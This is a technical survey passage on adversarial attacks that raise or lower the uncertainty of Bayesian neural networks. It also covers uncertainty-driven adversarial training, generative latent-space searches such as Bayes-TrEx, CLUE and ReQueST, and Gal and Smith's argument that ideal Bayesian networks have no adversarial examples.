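On a linear model with known gradients, the estimates were centred on the correct values. It is less clear how much removing the bias strengthens an attack. The main comparison is with a one-step attack that uses the same gradient estimates, so it only tests the benefit of taking many steps.

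### Ten training points or a thousand

Arce and colleagues first tried to raise uncertainty in a linear regression with two independent standard normal inputs and a noise variance of 1. The target had the same mean as the original prediction and four times its variance. With 1,000 observations, an attack with a budget of 2 failed to change the variance. With ten observations, it raised the variance, mostly by moving inputs away from the training data, but fell short of the target.

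The difference follows from the formula for the linear model. Changing the input doesn't affect the noise variance, so the whole increase of about 3 must come from the model part. When 700 of the 1,000 observations are used for training, each weight has a posterior variance of about 1/701, and an input would have to lie about 46 units from the origin to produce that increase. Hardly any training input lies more than 4 units from the origin. With ten training points, the required distance falls to about 6, which a typical input still can't reach with a budget of 2.

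They found an exception when the two inputs are strongly correlated. The training data then form a narrow band, and even 1,000 observations constrain the model little in the direction across it. With a correlation of about 0.98, an attack with a budget of 2 increased the variance, although it also shifted the mean. By the same formula, however, the effect should be modest. Moving two units across the band adds only about 0.05 to a noise variance of 1, compared with less than 0.01 when the inputs are independent.

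On three real datasets, the attacker aimed for twice the original mean and four times the original variance. With a budget of 0.5, the attack reduced the KL divergence between the prediction and the target from 20.0 to 8.4 for wine quality, from 31.5 to 15.8 for the heating needs of buildings, and from 4.0 to 0.9 for Californian house prices. These figures don't measure how easy it is to raise uncertainty, because moving the mean alone would also bring the prediction closer to the target. An attack on a BNN with three hidden units that predicts wine quality doesn't measure this either. It increased the variance notably but, most strikingly, it raised the probability of a quality score above 7.5 from almost zero to over 0.9.

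### Digits and letters

The classification experiment targets uncertainty more directly. Arce and colleagues used variational inference to train a BNN with two hidden layers of ten units each on MNIST. On clean images, predictive entropy was low for the digits and higher for the letters of notMNIST, as it should be. They then changed the images to raise the entropy for digits and lower it for letters.

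A budget of 0.5 raised the digits' entropy so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling digits from letters. This budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, not the change to each pixel. For pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels alters each by less than 0.02. An FGSM attack that changes every pixel by 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, makes a change of length 8.4. The network was evidently very fragile, but it had ten units per layer and may not be a good guide to larger networks. Both versions of the attack performed about equally well on letters, but the one that targets the whole distribution did better on digits.

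Lowering the letters' entropy was harder, but at a budget of 0.5 this too almost removed the difference between letters and digits. It was probably harder because predictive entropy rises if the networks disagree or are each unsure, but is low only when nearly all of them are confident in the same class. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) adds the geometric argument that predictive entropy rises towards the decision boundary, so an attack that raises entropy can aim for the boundary, whereas the regions of lowest entropy lie elsewhere.

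However, the experiment tested raising uncertainty only on digits and lowering it only on letters, so some of the asymmetry may come from the difference between the images. It also used predictive entropy throughout, so it doesn't show how far mutual information would have risen.

### Attackers who know only part of the system

So far, the attacker has had full access to the posterior. Arce and colleagues also tested attackers of the wine BNN who had less information. One had to guess the network's architecture, and another had only a third of the training data. Of two more, one knew only the seven most predictive of the wine's eleven measurements, and the other knew only the seven least predictive.

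Not knowing the architecture made almost no difference to attackers trying to raise a wine's expected market value to 3. With a budget of 0.5, the typical error was 0.43 for the attacker with the best seven measurements, 0.73 for the one with a third of the data, and 1.36 for the one with the worst seven measurements. When the target was a whole distribution, only the attacker with the worst seven measurements did much worse than one with full access.

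But in a second test, on synthetic linear regression, no attack succeeded at any budget. The attacker had a different dataset from the same source, assumed a narrower prior, and tried to raise the variance while keeping the mean fixed. The wine target also included a higher mean, and that may be the part that transferred between models. A second dataset from the same source gives similar average weights, so it is a good guide to how the mean responds. But if the inputs are independent and equally spread out, the least certain direction depends on chance variation in the sample, and another sample may well have a different one.

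An attacker who is unsure about the model can average over several candidate models, weighted by how plausible each seems. This adds only one sampling step per gradient. But the wine and regression results suggest that keeping the model secret protects the uncertainty score better than it protects the prediction, at least when the attacker tries to change only the uncertainty.

### Training on uncertain inputs

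The designer of a model can use the same search to make it more robust. Adversarial training normally replaces each training image with one that PGD has pushed towards a higher loss. Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, push it towards a higher entropy instead:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\hat y_w(x+\delta_u),\, y\big)\Big], \qquad \delta_u = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} H\big[p_w(\,\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big]$$

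Updating the weights requires the label $y$, but finding the perturbation $\delta_u$ does not. An optional variant adds the loss on the original image to the loss on the perturbed one.

The uncertainty search differs from PGD mainly at the decision boundary. Suppose that two classes lie at $-1$ and $1$ on a line, with the boundary at 0, and that the budget is 1.5. The loss for the left-hand class keeps growing to the right, so PGD moves its example from $-1$ to $0.5$. The example now lies among the other class but keeps its old label, and training on it damages the classifier. Entropy is highest at 0, so the uncertainty search stops there. The designer can therefore choose a large budget, and examples will move far if the classes are well separated and stop early if they are close.

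Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result for an idealised version of this example. Their algorithm takes a random number of ascent steps, so an altered example ends up, on average, halfway between its starting point and the current boundary. An imaginary learner then proposes a new boundary at random between the altered examples of the two classes. On average, the proposal lies halfway between the current boundary and the best one, which is midway between the classes. If the classifier moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to the proposal, it closes, in expectation, $\eta/2$ of the gap to the best boundary. Training with PGD has no such guarantee once the budget exceeds half the distance between the classes. The proof depends on the imaginary learner and covers only one dimension, so it offers intuition about deep networks but no guarantee.

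The tests below used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks designed to cause errors. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Augmentation means adding random variations of the training images. The figures are percentages of images that a network still classified correctly.

| Training data | Test budget | PGD training | Uncertainty-driven training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 62.7 | 64.2 |
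| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 31.2 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.01 | 72.9 | 76.9 |
| CIFAR-10 with augmentation | 0.03 | 47.6 | 37.1 |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 75.7 | 79.3 |
| SVHN | 0.03 | 43.3 | 39.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 73.9 | 74.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.2 | 58.3 | 49.6 |

Uncertainty-driven training did better than PGD training in all four comparisons with a small test budget, but worse in three of the four with a large one. It was also more accurate on clean images, for example 87.5% against 83.8% on CIFAR-10 with augmentation. It seems to balance accuracy and robustness differently, and PGD would be the better choice for someone mainly concerned about strong attacks.

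These experiments used a single network and no weight samples. Mutual information measures disagreement between sampled networks, so here it is zero and all the entropy is data uncertainty. Manunza's earlier experiments are closer to a Bayesian test. He trained variational BNNs and dropout networks on MNIST digits perturbed to raise either the variance of the sampled networks' outputs or their predictive entropy. Training on either kind of digit gave similar results and made the networks fairly robust to PGD. The BNN also had less model uncertainty on clean digits after training on the high-variance digits than after PGD training.

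Later work still links uncertainty to adversarial training but does not always search for inputs that raise uncertainty. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) starts from ordinary PGD examples on CIFAR-10 and argues for making them less certain. *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) uses a model that detects weak heart function in children. In each round, it selects the training samples with the highest entropy and then attacks them. This method finds existing uncertain samples, whereas the uncertainty search creates new ones.

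The 2024 work on uncertainty attacks suggests that ordinary adversarial training may make uncertainty harder to raise. If small changes can no longer move an input across the decision boundary, they are also less likely to bring it close to the boundary, where entropy is high. This argument does not show that adversarial training protects against attacks that lower uncertainty.

### Weak and noisy gradients

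A search for disagreement can fail at the first step. Mutual information is never negative and is zero when all the sampled networks agree exactly on an image, so such an image is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Clean digits come close to this minimum. In Manunza's variational BNN, the model part of the variance was only about $10^{-5}$, far smaller than the data part. A rule that uses only the sign of the gradient still takes a full-sized step, but when the gradient is this weak, the step's direction may depend largely on which weights were sampled. Starting from a slightly perturbed image avoids the exact minimum, and using more weight samples reduces the noise.

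Very confident networks cause a similar problem. If a network gives "7" a probability of 0.999999, even a sizeable change to the input barely alters that probability, and rounding can turn a tiny gradient into zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the affected pixels unchanged. The uncertainty can then appear stable only because the attack failed to start.

*Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) argues that the gradient of the loss can vanish when averaged over the posterior, and therefore attacks BNNs with optimisers that do not rely on this gradient. The argument does not necessarily apply to the gradient of uncertainty. In the linear model, if the posterior mean of both weights is zero, the sampled networks' slopes cancel on average and the mean prediction is flat, but the gradient of the variance is still $2\Sigma x$. The slopes cancel because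 they point in different directions, and a measure of disagreement can detect that difference.

Even a large gradient only shows how uncertainty changes near the current input. In the wine experiment of Arce and colleagues, the one-step attack was less stable than the repeated one and needed a larger budget to reach the target value. Repeated steps can still end at a local maximum, so Manunza also ran searches from several random starting points. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that no highly uncertain input exists within the budget.

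### Searching without a budget

Pagliardini and colleagues removed the budget and ran the search on a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They used 1,000 steps of size 0.001, enough to take a pixel from black to white. A person could still recognise what the photographs showed when the search maximised entropy, but many became unrecognisable when it maximised the loss. One would expect this if the entropy search stops at the nearest boundary while the loss search keeps going.

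The inputs that the search finds depend on how uncertainty is measured. A single network's entropy is high near the boundary between classes, whereas disagreement between networks can also be high far from all the training data. In the linear model, disagreement grows with the square of the distance, so the search keeps moving away from the data. In a toy problem, Pagliardini and colleagues used a network with a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model that predicts from similarity to the training points) as its last layer. Its entropy was high both at the boundary and in regions without training data, and the search moved examples towards both.

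A budget keeps the search near its starting point, but it also rules out realistic inputs that lie further away. Schwalbe-Koda, Tan and Gómez-Bombarelli (2021), in *Differentiable sampling of molecular geometries with uncertainty-based adversarial attacks*, found an alternative for networks that predict the energy of a molecule from the positions of its atoms. Their search moves the atoms so as to increase the disagreement of five networks about the forces between them. Instead of a limit on the movement, the objective contains the probability of finding the molecule in that shape at temperature $T$:

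$$\max_\delta\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{\bar E(x+\delta)}{kT}\right)\sigma_F^2(x+\delta)$$

Here $\bar E$ is the average predicted energy, $\sigma_F^2$ is the variance of the predicted forces and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. For ammonia, $kT$ is set to 20 kcal/mol, so a distortion that raises the energy by 20 kcal/mol is worthwhile only if it multiplies the variance by more than 2.7. The weak point is that the energy comes from the same networks whose predictions are in doubt.

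Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues then computed the true energies and forces of the new shapes and retrained the networks on them. In more than 100 repetitions of a two-dimensional test problem, networks trained on randomly distorted inputs had two to three times the error of networks trained on inputs generated this way, although they had more training points. For ammonia, 83% of the simulations run with the retrained networks remained physically plausible, compared with 63% after training on random distortions.

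The search also produced near-duplicates and local maxima where the uncertainty was still low. The general procedure therefore groups similar shapes and discards those with little disagreement before computing the energies of the rest. The search could explore the possible shapes less efficiently when it maximised disagreement about the energy instead of the forces.

The molecule's energy can be calculated from physics, and it shows which shapes are plausible. No such formula exists for photographs or handwritten digits, so if the search is to stay realistic, the plausibility of an image has to be learned from data.

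## Producing realistic high-uncertainty inputs with a generative model

There are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and almost none of them look like a digit. A search that may change any pixel can leave the realistic images within a few steps. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) shows this with an ambiguous digit. One step along the pixel gradient of a BNN's uncertainty made the network's prediction confident, but it also made the image look noisy.

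Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose the realistic ways of changing a digit, such as slanting it or thickening a stroke, span about 32 directions in the 784-dimensional pixel space. A change in a random direction then has, on average, only 32/784 (about 4%) of its squared length in those directions. The gradient isn't random, but it doesn't particularly tend to line up with those directions either.

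A search for disagreement can also succeed just by brightening the corners of an image. The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black (an input of 0), so the weights attached to them never affect the fit to the training data. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Brightening a corner makes these random weights affect the output of every sampled network, so the outputs diverge. The networks' uncertainty about such an image is real, but handwritten digits won't have bright corners.

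### Searching among latent codes

A generative model learns to produce new images that resemble its training images. Common kinds build each image from a short list of numbers, the latent code $z$, which follows a simple distribution such as a standard Gaussian. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses an image into a code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from the code. Training penalises inaccurate reconstructions and codes that stray from the Gaussian. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. Its generator turns random codes into images, while a second network learns to distinguish these from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

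Write $g(z)$ for the image that the generator makes from $z$. The search now changes the code instead of the pixels:

$$\max_z\; U\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda \log p(z)$$

As before, $U$ is the uncertainty score. The second term measures how probable the code is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters. For a standard Gaussian, $\log p(z)$ is $-\tfrac12\|z\|^2$ plus a constant, so the gradient is

$$J_g(z)^\top\, \nabla_x U\big(g(z)\big) - \lambda z$$

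where $J_g(z)$ contains the derivative of every pixel with respect to every latent coordinate. Multiplying by its transpose discards the part of the pixel gradient that no small change of the code could produce. If no code brightens the corner pixels, the search cannot brighten them.

The term $\lambda \log p(z)$ is still necessary, because a decoder produces an output for any code, including codes far from all those used in training. With two latent coordinates, the density at $(3,3)$ is about 3,000 times lower than at $(1,1)$, and the decoder may well produce a scribble there. The term penalises codes for their distance from the centre. Mutual information for ten digits lies between 0 and 3.32 bits, so the best code must satisfy $\|z\|^2 \le 6.64/\lambda$, since otherwise $z = 0$ would score higher. For $\lambda = 0.1$ this allows a distance of about 8 from the centre. Random codes with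 32 coordinates typically lie about 5.7 from the centre, so this limit permits quite unusual codes. For $\lambda = 1$ the limit is 2.6, and the search has to stay closer to the centre than almost any real digit's code.

### Does searching beat sampling at random?

Inputs that make a network more uncertain are often less plausible. Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) measured this effect in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*. They wanted realistic images that a well-trained classifier gets wrong, and searched for them by maximising Monte Carlo dropout uncertainty plus a plausibility term. Their VAE generates each image from a code and a label, so the intended digit is known. They compared this search with drawing codes at random and keeping the images that the classifier got wrong. For each method they collected 1,000 apparent errors, and a person then removed images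 that were unrealistic or did not match their label.

| | MNIST, search | MNIST, random | FashionMNIST, search | FashionMNIST, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,324 | 300,256 | 3,617 | 12,128 |
| Computing time | 17 min 50 s | 5 min 42 s | 23 min 13 s | 6 min 57 s |
| Valid errors out of 1,000 | 310 | 663 | 542 | 687 |

On MNIST, the classifier disagreed with the label on 30% of the images from the search, compared with 0.3% of the random ones, so high uncertainty was a very good predictor of apparent errors. But more than two thirds of these errors were due to a faulty image rather than the classifier. Measuring uncertainty also took so much computation that the search needed 3.5 seconds to find each valid error, compared with 0.5 seconds for random sampling. Byun and colleagues conclude that random sampling was better, at least with their objective.

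Their plausibility term may partly explain this. It sums $e^{-z_i^2}$ over the 32 coordinates, so moving one coordinate far from the centre lowers the total by at most 1 out of 32, whereas $\log p(z)$ would keep falling with distance. The comparison also counts errors, so the search might still be better for finding digits with high model uncertainty, whether or not the classifier gets them wrong. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) approaches the connection between errors and uncertainty from the other direction, by searching a latent space for inputs that reveal faults. On MNIST, this search tended to pass through regions of raised predictive uncertainty.

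### Bayes-TrEx: sampling at a chosen confidence

An optimiser finds one peak per run. *Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) instead samples many realistic images for which a classifier gives a chosen output. The "Bayes" in the name refers to inference about the images, and the classifiers are ordinary networks with fixed weights.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output and $p^*$ the desired one, for example 50% for "1" and 50% for "7". Ideally one would sample from the distribution of real images, restricted to those with $f(x) = p^*$ exactly. No sampler can do this in practice, because the permitted set is so thin that a random step almost never lands on it, and outside it the probability is zero everywhere, so there is no gradient to follow. Booth and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\sigma$ and sample codes from

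$$p(z \mid p^*) \;\propto\; p(z)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|f(g(z)) - p^*\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The logarithm of this is $\log p(z)$ plus a score, as in the search objective above, but the score now rewards closeness to a target. They set $\sigma$ to 0.05, so the sampler draws an image with a 60/40 output about 55 times less often than an equally plausible image with an even split. For ambiguity between two classes, they use a reduced version with only two numbers: the gap between the two classes, which should be 0, and their lead over the strongest other class, which should be 0.5.

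For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the sampler is HMC run over latent codes instead of weights. On MNIST, it draws 2,000 samples per target at 1.18 seconds each, which takes roughly 40 minutes. Booth and colleagues also tested a classifier for CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders. The rendering program has no usable gradient, so they instead made small random changes to the scene and accepted or rejected each one.

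On average, the network assigned a probability of 49% to each digit for the images sampled with the 1-or-7 target. Using a VAE as the generator, Booth and colleagues found ambiguous images for 38 of the 45 pairs of digits, but none for others, such as 0 and 7. Only 12 of the 10,000 images in the MNIST test set are comparably ambiguous, and they cover 10 pairs. Generated images that were equally ambiguous among all ten digits were blurry and unrealistic.

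The sampler rarely found ambiguous digits when it used a GAN, which produces sharper images than the VAE. Either the GAN's latent space is hard to search, or the classifier is seldom unsure about a sharp image. To find out which, Booth and colleagues trained a classifier to be ambiguous on purpose, so that it splits every 0 evenly between "0" and "1", and likewise for the other digits. Sampling with the same GAN then succeeded for all ten pairs, and they concluded that sharp digits rarely make an ordinary classifier unsure. This is probably right, but the test is easier than the original task. The altered classifier is unsure about nearly every image of a 0, whereas for the ordinary one the sampler must find a thin boundary. In any case, some of the ambiguity in the VAE's images probably comes from the VAE's own blur.

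To study novel classes, they trained a classifier on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9 and a GAN on the other five. None of the GAN's digits matches any of the classifier's labels, yet the sampler found images that the classifier assigned to some of those labels with about 99% confidence. A similar classifier for clothes was confident that various bags were sandals, shirts or ankle boots. The test set's table of errors shows no confusion of bags with ankle boots. In CLEVR, the classifier mistook cones, a shape it had never seen, for cubes.

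Bayes-TrEx targets confidence, not model uncertainty. Even with a BNN's averaged prediction, it could not distinguish inputs on which the sampled networks disagree from inputs on which they all give similarly uncertain predictions. But the method allows other targets, so one could replace $f$ with the mutual information computed from the sampled networks' predictions and search for images that score, say, 0.9 bits.

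### CLUE: changing an image until the network is sure

Antorán and colleagues run the search in the opposite direction. Their method, CLUE (Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations), starts from an image $x_0$ about which a BNN is uncertain and looks for a similar, realistic image about which it is sure. It minimises

$$H\big(g(z)\big) + \lambda_x \|g(z) - x_0\|_1$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty and the second term adds up the changes to the pixels. The search begins at the code that the encoder assigns to $x_0$ and takes at most 35 steps. The difference between the result and $x_0$ shows which strokes made the network unsure. In one example, CLUE corrected the lower part of a badly formed digit.

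Checking such explanations requires knowing whether the new image is less ambiguous or the BNN is only more certain about it. Antorán and colleagues trained a generator on real data and used it as the ground truth. They trained the BNN on images from this generator, so the correct label probabilities were available for any altered image. A change that only exploits a weakness of the BNN would not reduce the uncertainty in these correct probabilities. The researchers combined the reduction in uncertainty or error with the size of the change into a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On MNIST, CLUE scored 0.26 for model uncertainty and 0.27 for data uncertainty, while a single step along the pixel gradient scored 0.66 and 0.68.

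For data uncertainty in wine quality, however, the pixel step did better than CLUE, scoring 0.03 against 0.14. The wine inputs have 11 measurements instead of 784 pixels, so this result fits the geometric explanation, because a gradient step has fewer unrealistic directions to take when there are few inputs.

A user study tested CLUE on tabular law-school and criminal-justice data. For each question, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a case on which the BNN was uncertain and a CLUE version of it on which the BNN was certain. They then predicted whether the BNN would be certain about a third case, and were right 82% of the time. Separate groups of ten were right 62% of the time when other people had chosen the certain case, 62% when it was picked at random, and 53%, barely better than guessing, when it came from a gradient step.

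Reversing the sign of $H$ in the CLUE objective would make CLUE generate images near $x_0$ on which the network is uncertain, but raising uncertainty is harder than lowering it. Images that the network classifies confidently are usually typical digits, so lowering the uncertainty tends to keep the image realistic. Raising it pushes the image towards the edge of what the generator can draw, where Byun and colleagues got their invalid images.

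A weak generator makes this worse. When Antorán and colleagues passed uncertain MNIST digits through a small VAE, encoding and decoding alone lowered the predictive entropy a good deal. The VAE could not reproduce the odd features that had caused the uncertainty, and replaced them with normal ones. Larger VAEs preserved more of the uncertainty. With a weak generator, CLUE's explanations include unnecessary changes, and a search for high uncertainty may miss the images that have it.

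### Inductive ambiguity

A generated image can also be used to ask a person a question, which is needed when the training data fit more than one rule. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) illustrate this with an old parable about a network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues use the term inductive ambiguity identification for the problem of noticing such cases and asking the user for help only when necessary.

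Suppose that half of the networks in a BNN's posterior classify photographs by the tank and half by the brightness. Both halves fit the training photographs perfectly. For an American tank in sunshine they give opposite, confident answers, so mutual information is high, and one label from the user rules out half the posterior. A label for a smudged vehicle at dusk would not help identify the right rule, because every network is unsure about that image.

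But the sampled networks must include both rules. Brightness is much easier to learn than the shape of a tank, and if every network in the posterior relies on it, they will all confidently classify the sunny American tank as Soviet. Taylor and colleagues say that a Bayesian classifier could become uncertain in the right places if it had the right variables, such as one for how much the light matters, but that this is quite difficult in practice. They add that guarantees for active learning usually assume either very simple rules or test examples from the same source as the training data. Neither assumption holds for a system that may be shown American tanks in any weather.

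Labeling generated inputs is a long-standing difficulty. Baum and Lang had developed a method in which a network learns by constructing inputs and requesting their labels, and tested it on artificial target networks, which can label any input, however strange. In 1992 they reported that when people had to label handwritten digits, the algorithm typically showed them a blur midway between, say, a 5 and a 7, which they could not label reliably. Images near a class boundary are informative for the network because their class is uncertain, and people are often unsure about them too.

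### ReQueST

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, combine a generator, an ensemble and questions to a user. Their method, ReQueST, is meant for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Often nobody can write down the right reward, so a network has to learn it from a user's ratings. Rather than wait for the agent to do something instructive, and possibly dangerous, ReQueST invents a piece of behaviour $\tau$ and asks the user to rate it:

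$$\max_\tau\; J(\tau) + \lambda\log p(\tau)$$

The probability $p(\tau)$ comes from a generative model of the environment. For images, the search runs over the latent codes of a VAE. In the main version of $J$, four networks each classify every step of the behaviour as good, neutral or unsafe, and $J$ is the average KL divergence of their outputs from the ensemble's mean. Reddy and colleagues list mutual information as an untried alternative, but this average KL divergence equals the mutual information if the four networks are used to approximate the posterior. The proof uses the same algebra that splits predictive entropy into its two parts.

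Three other versions of $J$ target behaviour with high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or little resemblance to earlier questions. Searching for high predicted reward helps catch mistakes that an agent could exploit. After each round of questions, the four networks train on the new labels and the search starts again.

In the MNIST experiment, there is no behaviour, and a simulated user (another classifier) only labels generated digits. The training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, and the test environment only 0 to 4. ReQueST did much better than querying images from the training environment, but it could query the test digits only because its VAE had trained on all ten. A fairer comparison is with random images from the same VAE, and ReQueST still learned faster. Removing the queries about uncertain images made the results worse, so the search for disagreement evidently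 helped. Reddy and colleagues describe the uncertain images as ambiguous but coherent digits.

In a second task, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map and avoid a trap. With ReQueST, the learned reward classified 100% of the unsafe positions as unsafe, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that had learned only from behaviour in the training environment failed 75% of the time. These results are the paper's most striking, but they provide little evidence about generative models, because the states are points on the map, so there was no VAE, and $\lambda$ was zero. The agent also started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test, so the other methods had almost no chance to learn about the trap.

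The third task was a car-racing video game, modelled using a VAE with 32 latent dimensions and a learned model of how the scene changes. ReQueST again did better than the alternatives, including random behaviour generated by the same model, but here the most important questions were about behaviour with low predicted reward, such as driving off the road.

The best value of $\lambda$ depended on the task. An intermediate value worked best for MNIST and zero worked best for the map, while the racing game needed behaviour that followed the learned model strictly. Unrealistic questions helped when the test environment differed from the training environment. When Reddy and colleagues tested the MNIST and map models without this difference, ReQueST did no better than learning from real examples, and sometimes did worse.

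These experiments used simulated users, who can label any image without effort, so they don't show whether ReQueST overcomes the difficulty that Lang and Baum ran into. The term $\lambda \log p(\tau)$ should help, because it makes a generated image more likely to look like a digit, but it cannot make an image that is truly ambiguous between a 5 and a 7 easier to label. Reddy and colleagues suggest that users can at least tell whether a query is truly ambiguous or only the model is uncertain, and could use this to decide when to stop.

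Some recent work avoids the problem by getting answers from something other than a person. *Learning Where to Simulate* (2026) trains networks to imitate slow physics simulations. The algorithm constructs the settings it predicts will be most informative, and the simulator computes the correct answer for any of them, as Baum and Lang's target networks could. *Diffusion Active Learning* (2025) applies a related idea to X-ray tomography, which reconstructs an object from scans at different angles. A diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator, produces several images that all fit the scans so far. The images differ where the data are too sparse, so the algorithm picks the next angle to tell them apart, and the scanner provides the answer. This method uses disagreement between generated images instead of between sampled networks.

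### What the generator never learned

A VAE trained on digits has no code for a shoe, so a search of its latent space will never find any disagreement among the sampled networks about shoes. Antorán and colleagues note that, given an unfamiliar input, CLUE returns the nearest analogue from the training distribution, so a shoe would come back as some sort of digit. *Ambiguity Detection*, which proposes classifiers that can answer "I don't know", raises the same objection to relying on a VAE's latent space. One would have to assume that the space represents unseen data as well as seen data, which may be the assumption one wanted to avoid.

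In the tank photographs, only Soviet tanks appear in sunshine. A generator trained on them can produce the decisive image, an American tank in sunshine, only if it happens to have learned weather and vehicle as separate features that it can recombine. One remedy is to train the generator on more data than the classifier was trained on. Antorán and colleagues recommend using unlabelled images, which are often plentiful. ReQueST's VAE had the same advantage when it was trained on all ten digits.

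Image quality is a second limit. Byun and colleagues also trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of runways for taxiing aircraft. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. For reconstructed images, it was 6.6 on MNIST, 78 on CIFAR-10 and 161 on the runway photographs. They could not reliably generate realistic test images for CIFAR-10 or the runways. Generators have improved since, and *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* shows plausible results even for ImageNet. Sampling is harder to scale up than optimisation, and Booth and colleagues restrict Bayes-TrEx to latent spaces with few dimensions.

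Even a good generator can produce unrealistic images from some latent codes. Smith and Gal searched a grid of latent codes and found garbage images that a network classified with confidence. Gal and Smith used a generator's limited range to create Manifold MNIST, a dataset consisting entirely of VAE-generated digits, for which they can calculate each image's probability.

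## The argument that an ideal Bayesian network has no adversarial examples

Gal and Smith built Manifold MNIST to test a theorem about ideal BNNs. According to the theorem, a BNN has no adversarial examples if it fits its training data perfectly, respects every symmetry of the task and is uncertain wherever it has no data. An attacker looking for confident mistakes in such a BNN would find only inputs on which its sampled networks disagree.

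### Five premises

The theorem is about a classifier with classes 0 and 1, whose averaged output $p(x)$ is the probability of class 1. A prediction counts as confident if $p(x)$ is above $1-\epsilon$ or below $\epsilon$. The value $\epsilon$ is a threshold on the output, not a perturbation budget, and Gal and Smith suggest 0.1. An adversarial example is either an input far from the training data that gets a confident prediction, or a slightly altered version of a confidently classified input, where the altered version gets a confident prediction of the other class. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an altered 7 that gets a probability of 85% for "1" is not an adversarial example, because a confident prediction needs more than 90%.

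The premises are:

1. Unambiguous data: no training input appears with both labels.
2. Perfect fit: every sampled network outputs exactly 1 for training inputs of class 1 and exactly 0 for those of class 0.
3. Invariance: if a transformation of the input, such as shifting a digit by one pixel, never changes the correct label, it never changes a network's output either.
4. Continuity: the averaged output has no jumps.
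5. Uncertainty elsewhere: each training input has a ball around it in which the prediction is confident, and outside all these balls the mutual information is greater than $H(\epsilon)$, the entropy of a prediction with probabilities $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$.

Under the third premise, every transformed copy of a training input counts as a training input in the proof. Nobody trains the network on this augmented set, which may be infinite.

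### The proof

At a training input of class 1, every sampled network outputs 1, so the average is also 1. Because the average is continuous, it stays above 0.9 in a ball of some radius $\delta$ around that input. Similarly, each training input of class 0 has a ball in which the average stays below 0.1. Any input an attacker tries is either inside at least one of these balls or outside all of them.

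Inside a ball, the prediction is confident and matches the label at the centre. In the proof, this prediction counts as correct, so the input is not adversarial.

Outside the balls, the mutual information is greater than

$$H(0.1) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

Predictive entropy is never less than mutual information, so it is also above 0.469 bits. The averaged output must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, because a more extreme prediction would have lower entropy. The prediction is not confident, so again the input is not adversarial.

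The step inside the balls assumes that everything in a ball truly has the same label as its centre, which is not one of the premises. The radius depends only on the network's output. If a ball around a 7 were large enough to contain a proper 1, the network would confidently misclassify that 1, but the prediction would count as correct in the proof.

Gal and Smith say that the first premise can be relaxed, because the proof can use mutual information instead of entropy if the labels are noisy. The second premise is a stronger idealisation, because a classifier's usual output function reaches exactly 0 or 1 only with infinite weights.

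### Does the last premise assume the conclusion?

To a large extent it does. An adversarial example must receive a confident prediction, and the fifth premise rules out confident predictions everywhere except near the training data. The only remaining regions are the balls around the training points, which a one-line continuity argument covers.

Gal and Smith acknowledge that theirs is not an existence proof, and write that the interesting question is whether real BNNs approximately meet the definition. They also give reasons for optimism about the fifth premise. A BNN with one hidden layer of sine units approaches, as the layer gets wider, a Gaussian process whose uncertainty rises far from the training data. But the theorem needs uncertainty to rise fast enough, and in other Gaussian processes it rises too slowly or not at all.

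No continuous BNN trained on both classes can meet the definition as written. Just inside the outer surface of the region that the balls cover, the output is above 0.9 (or below 0.1), so by continuity it is at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1) on the surface itself. The entropy there, and hence the mutual information, is at most 0.469 bits. But the surface does not belong to the balls, so the fifth premise requires more than 0.469 bits there. The region must have a surface because the output has to cross from 0.9 to 0.1 somewhere, which means the balls can't fill all of space.

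The proof can be repaired by extending the balls to where the output is 0.8, while keeping 0.9 as the standard for a confident prediction. The entropy on the surface can then be as high as 0.72 bits, which leaves room for 0.469 bits of mutual information, and the rest of the proof works as before. The repaired premise is still demanding, because about two thirds of the entropy at the surface has to come from disagreement, and the network's confidence has to fall there in every direction, including the one an attacker would choose.

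### How large are the balls?

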